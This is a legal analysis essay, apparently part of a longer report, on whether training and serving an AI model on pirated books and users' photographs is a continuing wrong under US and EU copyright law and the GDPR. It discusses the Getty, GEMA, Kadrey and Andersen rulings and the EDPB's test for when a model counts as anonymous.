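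The novelist could also rely on outputs. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, reports that Stein ruled in December 2025 that copyright claims over AI outputs can proceed past the first stage of a case. The parties may dispute who makes such a copy. The newspapers argued in the alternative that ChatGPT's users were the direct infringers and that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to the infringement. If a court took that view of Larkfield's service, each output since December 2023 would still be recent enough to sue over, but she would also have to show that Larkfield was responsible for what its users did.

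A timely claim may still be worth little. If she seeks Larkfield's profits from the last three years, Larkfield can deduct its expenses and the share of its profits that came from anything other than her novel. It would attribute profits to its engineers, computers and the thousands of other books in the training data. If she discovered the infringement late, she could also seek profits from earlier years, but the same deductions would apply.

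### Whether serving the model is itself a continuing wrong

The novelist could avoid much of this if a court treated the whole period of deployment as one wrong. In *Jalla*, the spilled oil was only an after-effect because the source had stopped leaking. Larkfield is still running its model, paying for the servers and selling access every day, and it could switch the service off whenever it chose. The novelist could argue that this is more like the tree, which was still alive and taking water, than the oil.

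She can also argue that it would be unfair to treat the only wrong as having ended in 2021, because a developer that kept its sources secret for long enough could then profit from her book for the rest of the copyright term without paying. A footnote in WIPO's text of *Petrella* raises the same concern about MGM. Blocking the suit because of Petrella's delay would in effect have given the studio a free licence to the film for decades.

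The comparison with the tree has a serious weakness, because the tree took more water from the claimant's soil every day, while Larkfield's model does not obviously take anything further from the novelist when it writes a recipe. Copyright law does not forbid profiting from an old infringement. Ricks's college could also have reversed its decision at any time before he left, but that did not make the decision a continuing wrong.

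Control and profit are weak tests of whether a wrong is continuing. Burrows held that a person who creates a continuing nuisance remains liable even after losing the power to stop it. He cited a man who had put up a building that interfered with a market and could no longer enter the land to remove it. Control therefore cannot be what makes a wrong continue. Profit is a weak test because *Petrella* let MGM keep everything it had earned from the film before 2006, even though the studio was still selling it.

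Larkfield's best argument is that legal disputes have to end. Over time, witnesses forget and companies lose records, including records of which files went into a training run. A developer also needs to know at some point whether it can safely build on a model that cost millions of dollars. If serving the model continued the original wrong, the time limit on the 2021 copying would not start until Larkfield deleted the model. Burrows rejected the landowners' argument partly because it would likewise have kept restarting the time limit until someone cleaned up the oil.

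This is a good reason to protect Larkfield from old claims over the training, at least where the novelist knew about it and waited, but a much weaker reason to protect new copies. MGM had marketed *Raging Bull* for almost thirty years when Petrella sued, and the Supreme Court still let her challenge its recent sales. If Larkfield copies an infringing file again in 2025, it takes a new legal risk, even if its business is well established.

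In US copyright law, separate accrual therefore seems a better fit than a continuing wrong. If Larkfield is still making infringing copies, the novelist can sue over the recent ones without calling them part of a longer violation. If it is not, calling deployment a continuing wrong would make Larkfield liable for conduct that the Copyright Act does not forbid. The label would mainly let her sue over the events of 2021, and the discovery rule already allows that if she had no reason to know about them. The user whose photographs went into the same model has a more direct argument under European law, because deployment needs its own legal basis.

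## Whether model weights are an unlawful copy under copyright law

Larkfield made a copy of the weights for a new data centre in 2025. The novelist can sue over that copy only if copying the weights also copies her novel. Two European courts reached opposite conclusions on this kind of question in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the weights of an image generator were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. The Munich Regional Court held that the weights of OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics. Neither ruling is final, and no US court has decided the point.

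### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had copied millions of Getty photographs to train the model. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim over the training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim over the outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. Its remaining copyright claim was about the finished model.

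The claim relied on secondary infringement, which covers dealing in unlawful copies that somebody else may have made. Under the UK's 1988 copyright act, a company infringes if it imports an "infringing copy", or possesses or distributes one in the course of business, while knowing or having reason to believe that the copy is infringing. For an article made abroad, the court asks whether making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Without this rule, a company could avoid liability by pressing pirate DVDs abroad and importing them.

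Getty argued that Stable Diffusion met this definition because making the model in the UK would have required copying Getty's photographs onto computers there. On that reading, the weights could meet the definition without storing any photographs, and Getty accepted that they stored none.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Getty that an "article" could be intangible, such as a file of weights. But she dismissed the claim because the weights had never stored or reproduced the photographs, so they were not an infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper quote the judgment's explanation that the weights do not directly hold the pixel values of the training images, and that one image changes the parameters only slightly. Getty won a narrow trade mark point about watermarks in some early outputs, but the court made no order against the model on copyright grounds.

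The result depended a lot on Getty's concessions. A version of Stable Diffusion had memorised at least one training image, the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz. A photographer who could extract her own picture from the model would have a much stronger case than Getty's, without disputing anything Smith said about the law.

Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* previews the hearing in the week of 9 November 2026, at which Getty asked the Court of Appeal to find Stability liable after all. The court had not ruled by early December. Since Getty had given up its claim over training, the appeal can't settle whether training a model in Britain infringes copyright.

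### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine German authors, according to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI did not deny training on the lyrics and that the case concerned only two of its models, 4 and 4o. ChatGPT had returned the lyrics in answer to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training text, only what they have learned from the whole dataset, and that users are responsible for what they ask for.

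On 11 November 2025 the court compared the lyrics with the outputs and found them too long and complex to match by chance. It reasoned that if neither chance nor the prompt had supplied the words, they must have been in the weights. The EU's 2001 copyright directive gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", and the court held that this covers a text stored as probabilities. According to MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI*, the underlying theory is that a model can itself be an act of reproduction if it can regenerate protected content on request. The court treated the outputs as further infringements.

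OpenAI also relied on the text-and-data-mining exception, the EU rule that permits some copying of lawfully accessible works for automated analysis. The court refused to apply the exception to memorised lyrics. It ordered OpenAI to stop the infringements, disclose information about its use of the lyrics and pay damages, but rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT had violated the lyricists' personality rights by attributing garbled versions of the lyrics to them. OpenAI's appeal is pending.

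### GEMA v. Suno

The same Munich judges went further on 31 July 2026 in a case against Suno, a US company whose service turns a short text prompt into a finished song. GEMA sued over six compositions, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5", after Suno left a licensing request unanswered. This time GEMA claimed only for the music, not the lyrics.

Conventus Law, a legal publisher, reports that much of the technical background was undisputed. Suno had trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, including all six works. It had taken them from YouTube by bypassing a download restriction called the Rolling Cipher. Software then converted the recordings into small numeric units and rounded off the fine detail, so the finished model contained only weights, not recordings. The court found that those weights were on servers in Germany,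 and it did not consider Suno's denial because it came too late.

To show what the weights contained, GEMA gave Suno's service each song's lyrics, a style and a title, but no information about melody, harmony or rhythm. It repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno objected that GEMA had provoked the results, and that the model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The judges replied that GEMA's claim concerned six songs, not the whole dataset. They accepted that lyrics affect where the stresses fall, but reasoned that many different tunes fit the same words, so if the original tune appeared in the output, it had to come from the model.

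The court also held, convincingly, that repeating a prompt does not steer the model, because the input, the weights and the probabilities stay the same. Picking the best of 176 results adds at most log₂ 176, or about 7.5 bits, of information. Specifying three notes from a seven-note scale takes about 8.4 bits if each note is equally likely, so the picking cannot account for a whole melody. The court was less convincing when it refused to hear an expert because Suno had neither engaged with the published studies nor offered another explanation. An expert could have prompted the model with lyrics from songs released after its training, much as the book researchers tested new novels, and counted how often it produced a similar tune by coincidence.

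In the OpenAI case, the judges had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". For music, they asked only whether the parameters had taken over at least part of the content itself, beyond the patterns a model normally learns. They compared the model to a JPEG file, which scatters the information in an image, and to an MP3 file, which leaves out sounds people can't hear. Suno argued that a copy must have a stable, addressable location and play back the same way each time. The court found this condition met for anyone with full access to the parameters, and added that the reproduction right does not require repeatable playback.

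The court held that the text-and-data-mining exception can cover learning statistical patterns and the copies a developer needs for analysis, such as converted files and backups made while assembling a dataset. It does not cover keeping the song itself in the model, because authors receive no payment under the exception and would be left without protection. The judges added that if current technology can't prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. They also held that Suno had no lawful access to the recordings, because YouTube let people listen to the songs but not download them. Suno could not rely on having complied with the EU's AI Act either, because the Act's transparency duties do not replace a licence.

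The most important part of the ruling for deployment is that Suno infringed the right of communication to the public by putting a model that had memorised the songs behind a public interface. This held the songs ready for retrieval, which was enough to infringe even if nobody ever retrieved one. GEMA had first relied on the narrower right of "making available", which covers giving people access to a work at a time and place they choose. That argument failed because a user might need 176 attempts and could not call up a song at will.

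Suno argued it was only an intermediary for its users. The court held it directly liable because its model produced the songs in response to open-ended prompts and Suno controlled the training and the infrastructure. Conventus Law notes that this reasoning would not apply to a provider whose model has memorised nothing, or whose model produces copies only when users push it to. Such a provider might still be liable as an intermediary.

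The court prohibited four acts in relation to the six works:

- copying them in the United States for training
- reproducing them in Germany through memorisation in the model
- communicating them to the public by offering the model
- reproducing and communicating them through the outputs

Under the ruling, Suno must also pay damages and reveal how widely it used the songs, though GEMA had limited both claims to four of the works. The judges applied US law to the training in the United States and rejected fair use, but they left open whether weights are copies under US law. The ruling was not final, and Conventus Law expected an appeal. Whether the injunction covers model versions after 3.5 and 4 will be decided at the enforcement stage.

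### Why London and Munich disagreed

The rulings differ mostly because the facts differed. Getty accepted that the weights stored no photographs, so Smith had no memorised photograph to rule on. GEMA brought outputs that matched its members' works, and neither OpenAI nor Suno disputed having trained on those works. The type of work probably mattered too. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so they recur often in training data, while a stock photograph may appear only a few times in a dataset of billions. A judge can also compare lyrics with an output line by line.

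The legal tests also differed. Getty no longer had a claim over the act of copying, so it had to show that the model itself was an infringing copy. GEMA could rely on the reproduction right, which covers copying in any form. Britain has a similar right, which expressly includes storing a work electronically in any medium. A British court given GEMA's evidence might therefore agree with the Munich court. The Munich court would probably also have ruled against Getty, because it required at least part of the work to be in the parameters.

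The rulings are more compatible than the headlines suggested, but they differ on whether it matters how a model stores a work. Smith gave some weight to the storage method, including the fact that the model does not hold images as pixels. The Munich judges thought the format did not matter as long as the model contained the work. Their view seems more persuasive, since an MP3 is a copy of a recording even though it does not resemble a sound wave.

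### The Advocate General's opinion in Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the question for the whole EU, because its rulings bind national courts. In its first case on generative AI, which comes from Hungary, the news publisher Like Company says that Google used its articles to train the Gemini models and reproduced them in Gemini's answers. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, one of the court's Advocates General, advised the judges on how to decide the case.

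The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises that advice. Szpunar considers the questions about training inadmissible because they are hypothetical, as there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles. Training is also not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use that the publishers' special right covers. He still answers the questions for completeness, and concludes that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training. However, *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that developers may not draw on plainly illegal sources such as pirate sites and shadow libraries. Larkfield therefore could not use the exception for its pirated books.

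*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) discusses "the trained model in itself" in a separate passage, under a heading that describes the use of protected works for training as involving acts of reproduction. Szpunar warns in the introduction that his views on the hypothetical questions are sometimes provisional and that he may refine them in later cases. The court's press release gives his conclusion on training but none on whether a finished model is a copy. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they may not rule on model weights in this case.

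His advice on training is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's remark that unavoidable memorisation takes all training outside the exception. A rule that generally permits training would mean little if every large model lost its protection by memorising a few famous texts. But even if the exception covers training, it might not cover a copy that stays in the weights. EU law lets a developer keep copies made under the exception only as long as text and data mining requires them. GEMA could argue that the mining ends when training does, and that selling songs from the finished model is not mining.

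### The American cases

American authors have argued that a model is a copy of their work, and also that it is a derivative work, meaning an adaptation such as a translation or a film version. The second argument would have helped authors whose books a model had not memorised, because they could have relied on the training alone.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors argued that Meta's Llama models were infringing derivative works because the models could not function without the expression taken from the authors' books. In November 2023 Judge Vince Chhabria called this argument "nonsensical" and dismissed the claim. Lemley and Cooper explain that a derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the protected expression in the original, which is also the standard for a copy. An author who claims that a model is a derivative work must therefore still show that it contains her work.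 In May 2026 a New York judge rejected a similar claim that a music generator's outputs were derivative works simply because of its training data.

*Andersen v. Stability AI* has gone better for the claimants. Several visual artists sued Stability and other companies over Stable Diffusion, which was also the product in the Getty case. In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims but let them try again, asking them to explain their claim that the model contained "compressed copies" of their images. Their new complaint quoted Emad Mostaque's boast about how far Stability had compressed its training images.

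In August 2024 Orrick allowed the artists' copyright claims to proceed, including the claim that the model itself infringes. He reasoned that the model might contain their works as mathematical representations, and that storing them in this form did not defeat the claim at such an early stage. Because he had to assume that the facts in the complaint were true, his order does not establish that Stable Diffusion contains any of the artists' pictures. Smith ruled after a trial, and Getty had conceded that the model does not store copies of its works.

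In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office accepts that weights can be a copy, reasoning that a file of weights is stable enough to meet the statute's requirements. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no case in support. Courts may find the report persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

### Lemley and Cooper's functional test

Lemley and Cooper offer the most detailed account of what US courts are likely to do. They predict that a court will find a copy in a model only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They call this conclusion tentative and would prefer a different law. They disclose that Lemley has represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, so he is not a neutral observer.

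The US Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a transitory period. The definition has a drafting error, because it describes fixation as something done by the author or with the author's permission. If courts read it literally, no unauthorised copy could infringe. They ignore the error, but it makes the exact wording a poor guide in difficult cases.

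Under the article's test, whether a model contains a work depends on how much a person has to put in to get the work out. Someone can type all of *Hamlet* in Microsoft Word, but Word does not contain the play, because the typist supplies every line. A filing system does contain it if a file name is enough to bring it up. Language models fall between the two, depending on the book.

At one extreme, Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost in full, with the same result each time. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably call this a copy, or near-perfect blueprints for one. At the other extreme, the same model did not reproduce *Sandman Slim* in thousands of attempts, and they see no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense.

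It is harder to say whether the weights contain a copy of a work when the model reproduces it only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Suppose a prompt produces a passage from the novel once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 attempts produce different texts, and nobody would say that the weights store every text the model can produce, since there are more of those than atoms in the observable universe. If those 999 texts come into being only when the model generates them, it seems arbitrary to say that the infringing one was in the weights all along. On this view, the weights hold material from which the passage can be generated, and the copy is made when the model responds to a user's prompt.

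The article also gives the best reply to this argument. Judging by tests on books published after training, a particular 50-token passage that a model has not memorised may have a probability between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻¹⁶. One in 1,000 is at least ten trillion times higher. The model's general skill with English cannot explain that difference, so training must have left something specific to the passage in the weights. A passage with a one-in-1,000 probability may still be the most likely continuation, and a suitable search will then return it every time. Whether the passage is "easy to extract" therefore depends on the search method as well as the weights.

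A weakness of the test is that the same weights could contain no copy in 2026 and a copy in 2028 only because someone had invented a better way to search them. Lemley and Cooper accept that the answer will vary with the model, the work and the state of extraction research. The test also gives a different result from the Munich judgment in close cases. GEMA needed as many as 176 attempts to get a match, which the Munich court accepted as proof of a copy. An American court applying the test might find that the weights contain no copy of the same song.

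If a model's weights were found to contain a copy of a book, each new copy of the weights would also copy the book, even if no one saw an infringing output. The book's author would not need to show that the weights contain all of it, because copying a substantial excerpt can infringe. Developers that release their weights would face more liability than those that keep them private, which the article regards as bad policy.

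A developer would still have defences. A court might treat a copy as trivial if users cannot practically reach it, for instance because extracting it takes 1,000 tries or an output filter blocks it. US courts have used similar reasoning for artworks that appear briefly in the background of a film, though nobody has yet tested it on a model. Two district courts have also held that training is fair use, and the developer could argue the same for the copy in the weights.

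### The argument over GEMA

Cooper and Grimmelmann support the Munich court's main premise, because they hold that extracting a memorised work recovers a copy already in the weights. Lemley and Cooper accept this technical account but doubt that every memorised work is legally a copy. Cooper co-wrote both papers, so they differ mostly on how US courts will read the statute.

Critics of the GEMA rulings want the law to focus on other stages. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticizes lawyers for describing training as a single act. The developer clearly makes ordinary copies when it collects and prepares the data, and mostly short-lived ones during training, but the trained model is something separate. If that is right, the infringement lies in the dataset, and the developer may have finished committing it before launching the service.

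Okoń, in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, questions whether a probabilistic encoding that nobody can perceive directly should count as a reproduction. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, objects to treating statistical patterns in weights as copies. He was responding to questions Szpunar asked at the hearing in the Google case.

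Another group of critics, Haviv and colleagues, compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan holds some information about what a person saw, but a separate program has to turn it into an image. Lemley and Cooper answer that extraction uses no separate program. The model produces the text itself, and careful researchers check that the prompt did not supply it.

The critics are right that most training leaves no copy of any particular work, and a court that didn't examine the evidence would get many cases wrong. Their objection about the format of the weights is much weaker. If a company can get nearly all of a novel from a file by entering the novel's first few words, an author will reasonably see little difference between that file and an e-book.

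A better objection is that a copy nobody ever sees does the author little harm. Lemley and Cooper have some sympathy with this and would prefer a rule based on outputs that reach people. But they do not think that is current law in the United States, where copyright protects even unpublished letters and courts have generally refused to limit it to copies that communicate something to a reader. Courts could move towards such a rule by extending the cases on temporary copies made during streaming, though model weights last much longer than a few seconds of buffered video.

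### What the answers mean for a model still in service

The table applies the competing approaches to Larkfield's model in December 2026. It assumes that Larkfield has no licence, and it leaves outputs aside.

| Approach | If the weights contain the novel | If the model memorised nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Munich court | Storing the weights in Germany and offering the service there can both infringe | The weights and the service do not infringe |
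| High Court in *Getty* | Possessing the model for business infringes if Larkfield knows, or has reason to believe, that it holds a copy | The model is not an infringing copy |
| Getty's argument on appeal | Same as above | The model may still be an infringing copy because of how Larkfield made it |
| Lemley and Cooper's test for US law | Each new copy of the weights may infringe if the novel is easy to extract, subject to fair use | Copying the weights does not infringe |

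The Munich approach gives the novelist her best argument that the wrong continues. Larkfield offers the model to the public every day, and it could stop at any time. But the court also said that the act of communication is complete once the provider enables access. Larkfield would reply that it therefore communicated the novel once, on launch day in November 2022, and has merely left the service running since. The novelist would answer that users can reach the service today only because Larkfield keeps it open, and that the court prohibited the offering itself.

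British law could create a continuing wrong more directly, through its ban on possessing infringing copies. Larkfield might have been able to plead ignorance in 2022, but that would be much harder once the novelist had sent it the results of an extraction test.

In the United States she would have to point to a new act of copying, such as the one for the new data centre in 2025. Starting a server may also count, because a federal appeals court held in 1993 that loading software into a computer's memory makes a copy. Two other appeals courts have since ruled that storing data for a few seconds does not make a copy. Those rulings may not help Larkfield much, because a server usually keeps the weights in memory for as long as it handles requests.

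If the model memorised nothing, the novelist loses most of this. She can still sue over the downloading and training in 2021 if she is in time, and the use of pirated books would count heavily against a defence under the EU exception. But the weights are not a copy merely because the source was unlawful or because her novel slightly improved the model's dialogue. The service could still infringe in other ways. Szpunar advised that a chatbot may infringe when it fetches a news article from the web and repeats its recognisable expression, even if the model never trained on that article.

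Proving that a model memorised nothing is harder. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of the books in the Books3 collection took more than a year of processor time, and Books3 was a small part of what Meta trained on. Larkfield could test the novels of people who sue it, but it could not check every book. Even a test that found no memorisation might not protect it in Britain. If the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's reading of the 1988 act, a model can be an infringing copy of books it does not contain, and a company that knows how the model was made could infringe for as long as it keeps the model in its business.

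## Whether running the model is unlawful processing of personal data

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), storing and using personal data both count as processing, and all processing needs one of six legal bases, such as consent, a contract with the person, or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not override. If Larkfield's weights hold the user's photographs, Larkfield is still storing them and needs a legal basis to do so. The user can therefore complain about Larkfield's processing in 2026 without showing that it copied his photographs again.

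The GDPR's introduction shows that this duty lasts as long as the processing does. When the regulation began to apply in May 2018, companies already held years of data collected under older rules. Under one of its recitals (explanatory passages), they were to bring processing already under way into line with the new rules. A company that had lawfully collected an address in 2010 still needed a legal basis for keeping it in 2018. Similarly, a company that began processing data unlawfully can make its later processing lawful. If Larkfield had obtained valid consent from its users in 2024, it could have stored their photographs lawfully from then on, though its earlier storage would still have been unlawful.

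This makes the GDPR a much better fit for a continuing-wrong argument than US copyright law, under which Larkfield does nothing new by leaving a weights file on a disk. National law sets limitation periods, which vary, but a complaint about storage in December 2026 concerns conduct in that month. Authorities also consider how long an infringement lasted when they set a fine.

However, the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. If the weights contain no personal data, Larkfield stopped processing the training photographs once it had trained the model and deleted the files. The user's case against the deployed model, like the novelist's, therefore depends on what the weights contain.

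### The EDPB's test for an anonymous model

The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, and leaves national authorities to examine each one. A model is anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training data directly from it is insignificant, and the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, is also insignificant. Both conditions must hold for every person whose data the developer used, given all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

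Some models cannot count as anonymous because their purpose is to give out personal data. The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate that person. For other models, an authority looks at the training data, who can reach the model, how much time and money it would take to extract personal data, and what technology is available. A model that anyone can download needs to be more resistant to attack than a model that only employees can use. Larkfield keeps its weights private, but the authority should also consider what would happen if they leaked.

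An output filter helps with only one of the two conditions. It can stop customers from obtaining a photograph through queries, but somebody with the weights can run the model without the filter. If a model outputs a false date of birth for a real person in its training data, the EDPB treats even that false date as potentially personal data, inferred statistically rather than copied.

The EDPB does not define "insignificant" numerically, and a low probability per query can mislead. Suppose one query in a million returns a recognisable photograph of a real Larkfield user. A single customer would almost never see one, but a service that answers five million queries a day would return about five such photographs daily.

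The developer has to provide the evidence, so Larkfield has to show that the photographs are not in the model's weights. This differs from the novelist's case, where she has to show that the weights contain her book. An authority can ask the developer for the results of attacks on the model, details of the measures taken during training, and the ratio of training data to parameters. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. If the authority can't confirm from the documents that the developer took effective steps to anonymise the model, it can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

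Because the test must hold for every person, one memorised photograph makes the whole model non-anonymous, even if the weights contain nobody else's photograph. A second user could cite the first user's photograph to disprove Larkfield's anonymity claim, but to have his own data erased, he would still need some reason to think it was in the model. An authority can deal with this problem more easily than an individual, because it can investigate the whole model and demand the developer's records.

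### The Hamburg thesis and California's definition

In July 2024, five months before the EDPB adopted its opinion, the Hamburg data protection authority took the opposite view in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. It argued that a language model stores no personal data, so keeping one is not processing personal data. In its view, people could demand access, correction or erasure for prompts and outputs, but not for the model. The authority also concluded that unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

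Language models process text as tokens, which may be only fragments of a name. Hamburg argued that no token or weight points to a particular person in the way that an IP address or a vehicle identification number can. On this account, a model that outputs a name has assembled it anew. Hamburg also doubted that extraction attacks count as means reasonably likely to be used, because of the effort they require.

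Splitting text into tokens does not show that the text is gone from the model. *Harry Potter* was also split into tokens to train Llama, and researchers recovered nearly all of it. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), which the EDPB cites. The EDPB responds that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that hides the connection.

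Hamburg's case is stronger if the claim covers most people rather than everyone. A private person may appear in the training data only once or twice, and models rarely memorise text that occurs so few times. Running the model may therefore process none of that person's data from the training set. This is a reason to test each model, as the EDPB requires, but it doesn't justify a rule that no language model ever stores personal data.

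California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, provides that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", such as compressed files, encrypted files and AI systems that can output personal information. Californian users therefore do not have to argue about whether a model's weights can count as personal information.

The consequences are smaller than in Europe, because California's privacy law does not generally require a legal basis for processing. It gives people rights, such as the right to have a business delete information it collected from them, subject to exceptions. A model can hold personal information lawfully until somebody exercises one of those rights. The definition also depends on what a system can output, so a company could argue that a reliable output filter takes its system outside the definition. That argument would fail under the EDPB's test, under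 which direct access to the weights also counts.

### Three scenarios for an unlawfully trained model

The Irish authority also asked the EDPB what unlawful training means for later use of the model. The EDPB answered with three scenarios, which cover only training that lacked a legal basis.

**The same company trains and deploys the model, and the weights hold personal data.** This is Larkfield's position if the model has memorised photographs. An authority can then act against the deployment because the training was unlawful. If the authority orders Larkfield to delete the photographs that were processed unlawfully, Larkfield is no longer allowed to process them in the model.

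Without such an order, the answer depends on whether training and deployment serve separate purposes, and on how far the lack of a legal basis for training affects the later deployment. The EDPB leaves both questions to a case-by-case assessment. A company that relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis must have a lawful and real interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it. The EDPB's one concrete instruction is to consider the unlawful training under the third condition, for example because people would not expect a company to go on using data it should never have used.

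Larkfield would probably do badly because its users gave it their photographs for storage, nobody told them about the training, and faces are hard to change. A developer that collected public web pages and failed to document its legal basis properly might still pass, particularly if it removed most personal details before training. So the EDPB does not treat unlawful training as automatically making later use of the model unlawful, but it still takes that training into account after launch. National law can be stricter. The EDPB notes that Italy's data protection code forbids the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

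**Another company deploys the model, and the weights hold personal data.** The company that buys Larkfield's weights in 2027 must have its own legal basis. An authority would ask whether the buyer had checked both where the data came from and whether an authority or court had already found an infringement. A buyer that ignored a published decision against Larkfield would struggle to claim it didn't know about the infringement. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the deployment creates greater risks for the people in the training data.

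Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must declare that they comply with data protection law. The buyer can show the authority such a declaration, but it is not conclusive. Filters that Larkfield built in and the buyer cannot remove would help, because they lower the risk to users. It is unclear how much a buyer must investigate when the seller will not disclose its training data and no authority has looked into it.

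If the developer anonymises the model before anybody deploys it, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the unlawful training should not affect that operation. When a customer types personal details into the service, the GDPR covers those details, but the unlawful training does not make processing them unlawful.

This third answer is the closest European data protection law comes to treating the wrong as over once training ends. It also creates an odd incentive, because a developer could take data without permission, train on it, and keep the benefit as long as no personal data could be recovered from the model. The EDPB limits this by allowing authorities to act against the original training and against the anonymisation, which is also processing. It lists erasing the model among the possible measures for unlawful training. An authority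 might therefore claim the power to order a model deleted even when running it is lawful.

### Erasure and the powers of authorities

Under Article 17(1)(d) of the GDPR, a person can demand that a company erase their personal data if the company has processed it unlawfully. The company must do so without undue delay, unless an exception applies, such as the need to keep the data for a legal claim. The company can erase the original photographs by deleting the files, but to erase photographs held in the weights, it would have to change or replace the model. Machine unlearning may be enough, depending on what the method can guarantee.

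Authorities have wider powers under Article 58(2). They can reprimand a company, order it to bring its processing into compliance, limit or ban the processing, order erasure, and impose a fine. A ban applies to the use of the model and can take effect quickly, while an erasure order applies to the data and may extend to the model's weights if they contain that data.

The Court of Justice dealt with erasure orders in March 2024, in a case that did not involve AI. In 2020 the municipality of Újpest, a district of Budapest, planned to support residents who were struggling because of the pandemic. It obtained personal data from the state treasury and a government office to check who qualified. The Hungarian data protection authority found that the municipality had not properly informed the people concerned, and ordered it to erase the data of those who were eligible but had not applied. The municipality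 objected that nobody had asked for erasure.

The Court held that an authority can order erasure without a request, whether the data came from the people themselves or from another source. It read Article 17 as giving individuals a right to request erasure and placing a separate duty on the company to erase unlawfully processed data. If an order depended on a request, a company could keep unlawfully processed data about people who did not know it had the data, which includes most people in a training dataset. An authority could therefore act for all of Larkfield's users without waiting for each of them to discover what had happened.

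Applying this to AI models, the EDPB says an authority may order the developer to erase the part of the dataset it processed unlawfully. Where that is not possible, the authority may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. The authority should weigh the risks to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and what is technically and financially feasible. The developer can argue that retraining would remedy the breach with less damage.

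These powers are strongest when the model contains personal data, because Article 58(2) refers to erasing personal data. For an anonymous model, an authority would have to justify deletion as a remedy for the original training. The EDPB's list of measures supports that justification, but a developer could reasonably object that no personal data is left to erase. That objection would be harder to make if, as with Larkfield's face recognition, the unlawful photographs had supplied most of the model's value.

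### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed changes to these rules in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposed Article 88c would have let companies rely on legitimate interest to use personal data for AI. EDPB and EDPS (2026), co-written by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, pointed out that Opinion 28/2024 already allows legitimate interest in some cases. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the two bodies saw no need for a special provision.

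Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that the member states rejected the article in April 2026. On 21 October they agreed on a position that includes it again, as Article 88bis. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position. The article is not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the institutions then have to negotiate a common text.

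Article 88bis would cover the operation of AI models as well as their development. Cornelißen writes in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that a company would still have to weigh its interest against those of the people concerned, and that people could object to the processing whatever its legal basis. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the safeguards merely repeat existing law. If Cornelißen is right, unlawful training would still count against Larkfield when the interests are weighed, but if noyb is right, the first of the EDPB's three scenarios would lose most of its force for models trained or run after the change.

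The Council position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data, which bears on whether weights contain any. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments had opposed the Commission's narrower definition since February. But they would add an article on pseudonymised data, meaning data with the identifying details replaced. Cornelißen reports that such data would not count as personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. The buyer of Larkfield's weights might use this rule to argue, for example, that it cannot connect a memorised face to a name. The argument would fail if the buyer passed the model to somebody who could make the connection.

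The Council would also create an exception for especially sensitive data, such as health data, that remains in training data although the developer did not mean to collect it. A developer that finds such data would have to delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a May draft set a lower threshold, letting developers protect the data instead of erasing it if erasure would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model.

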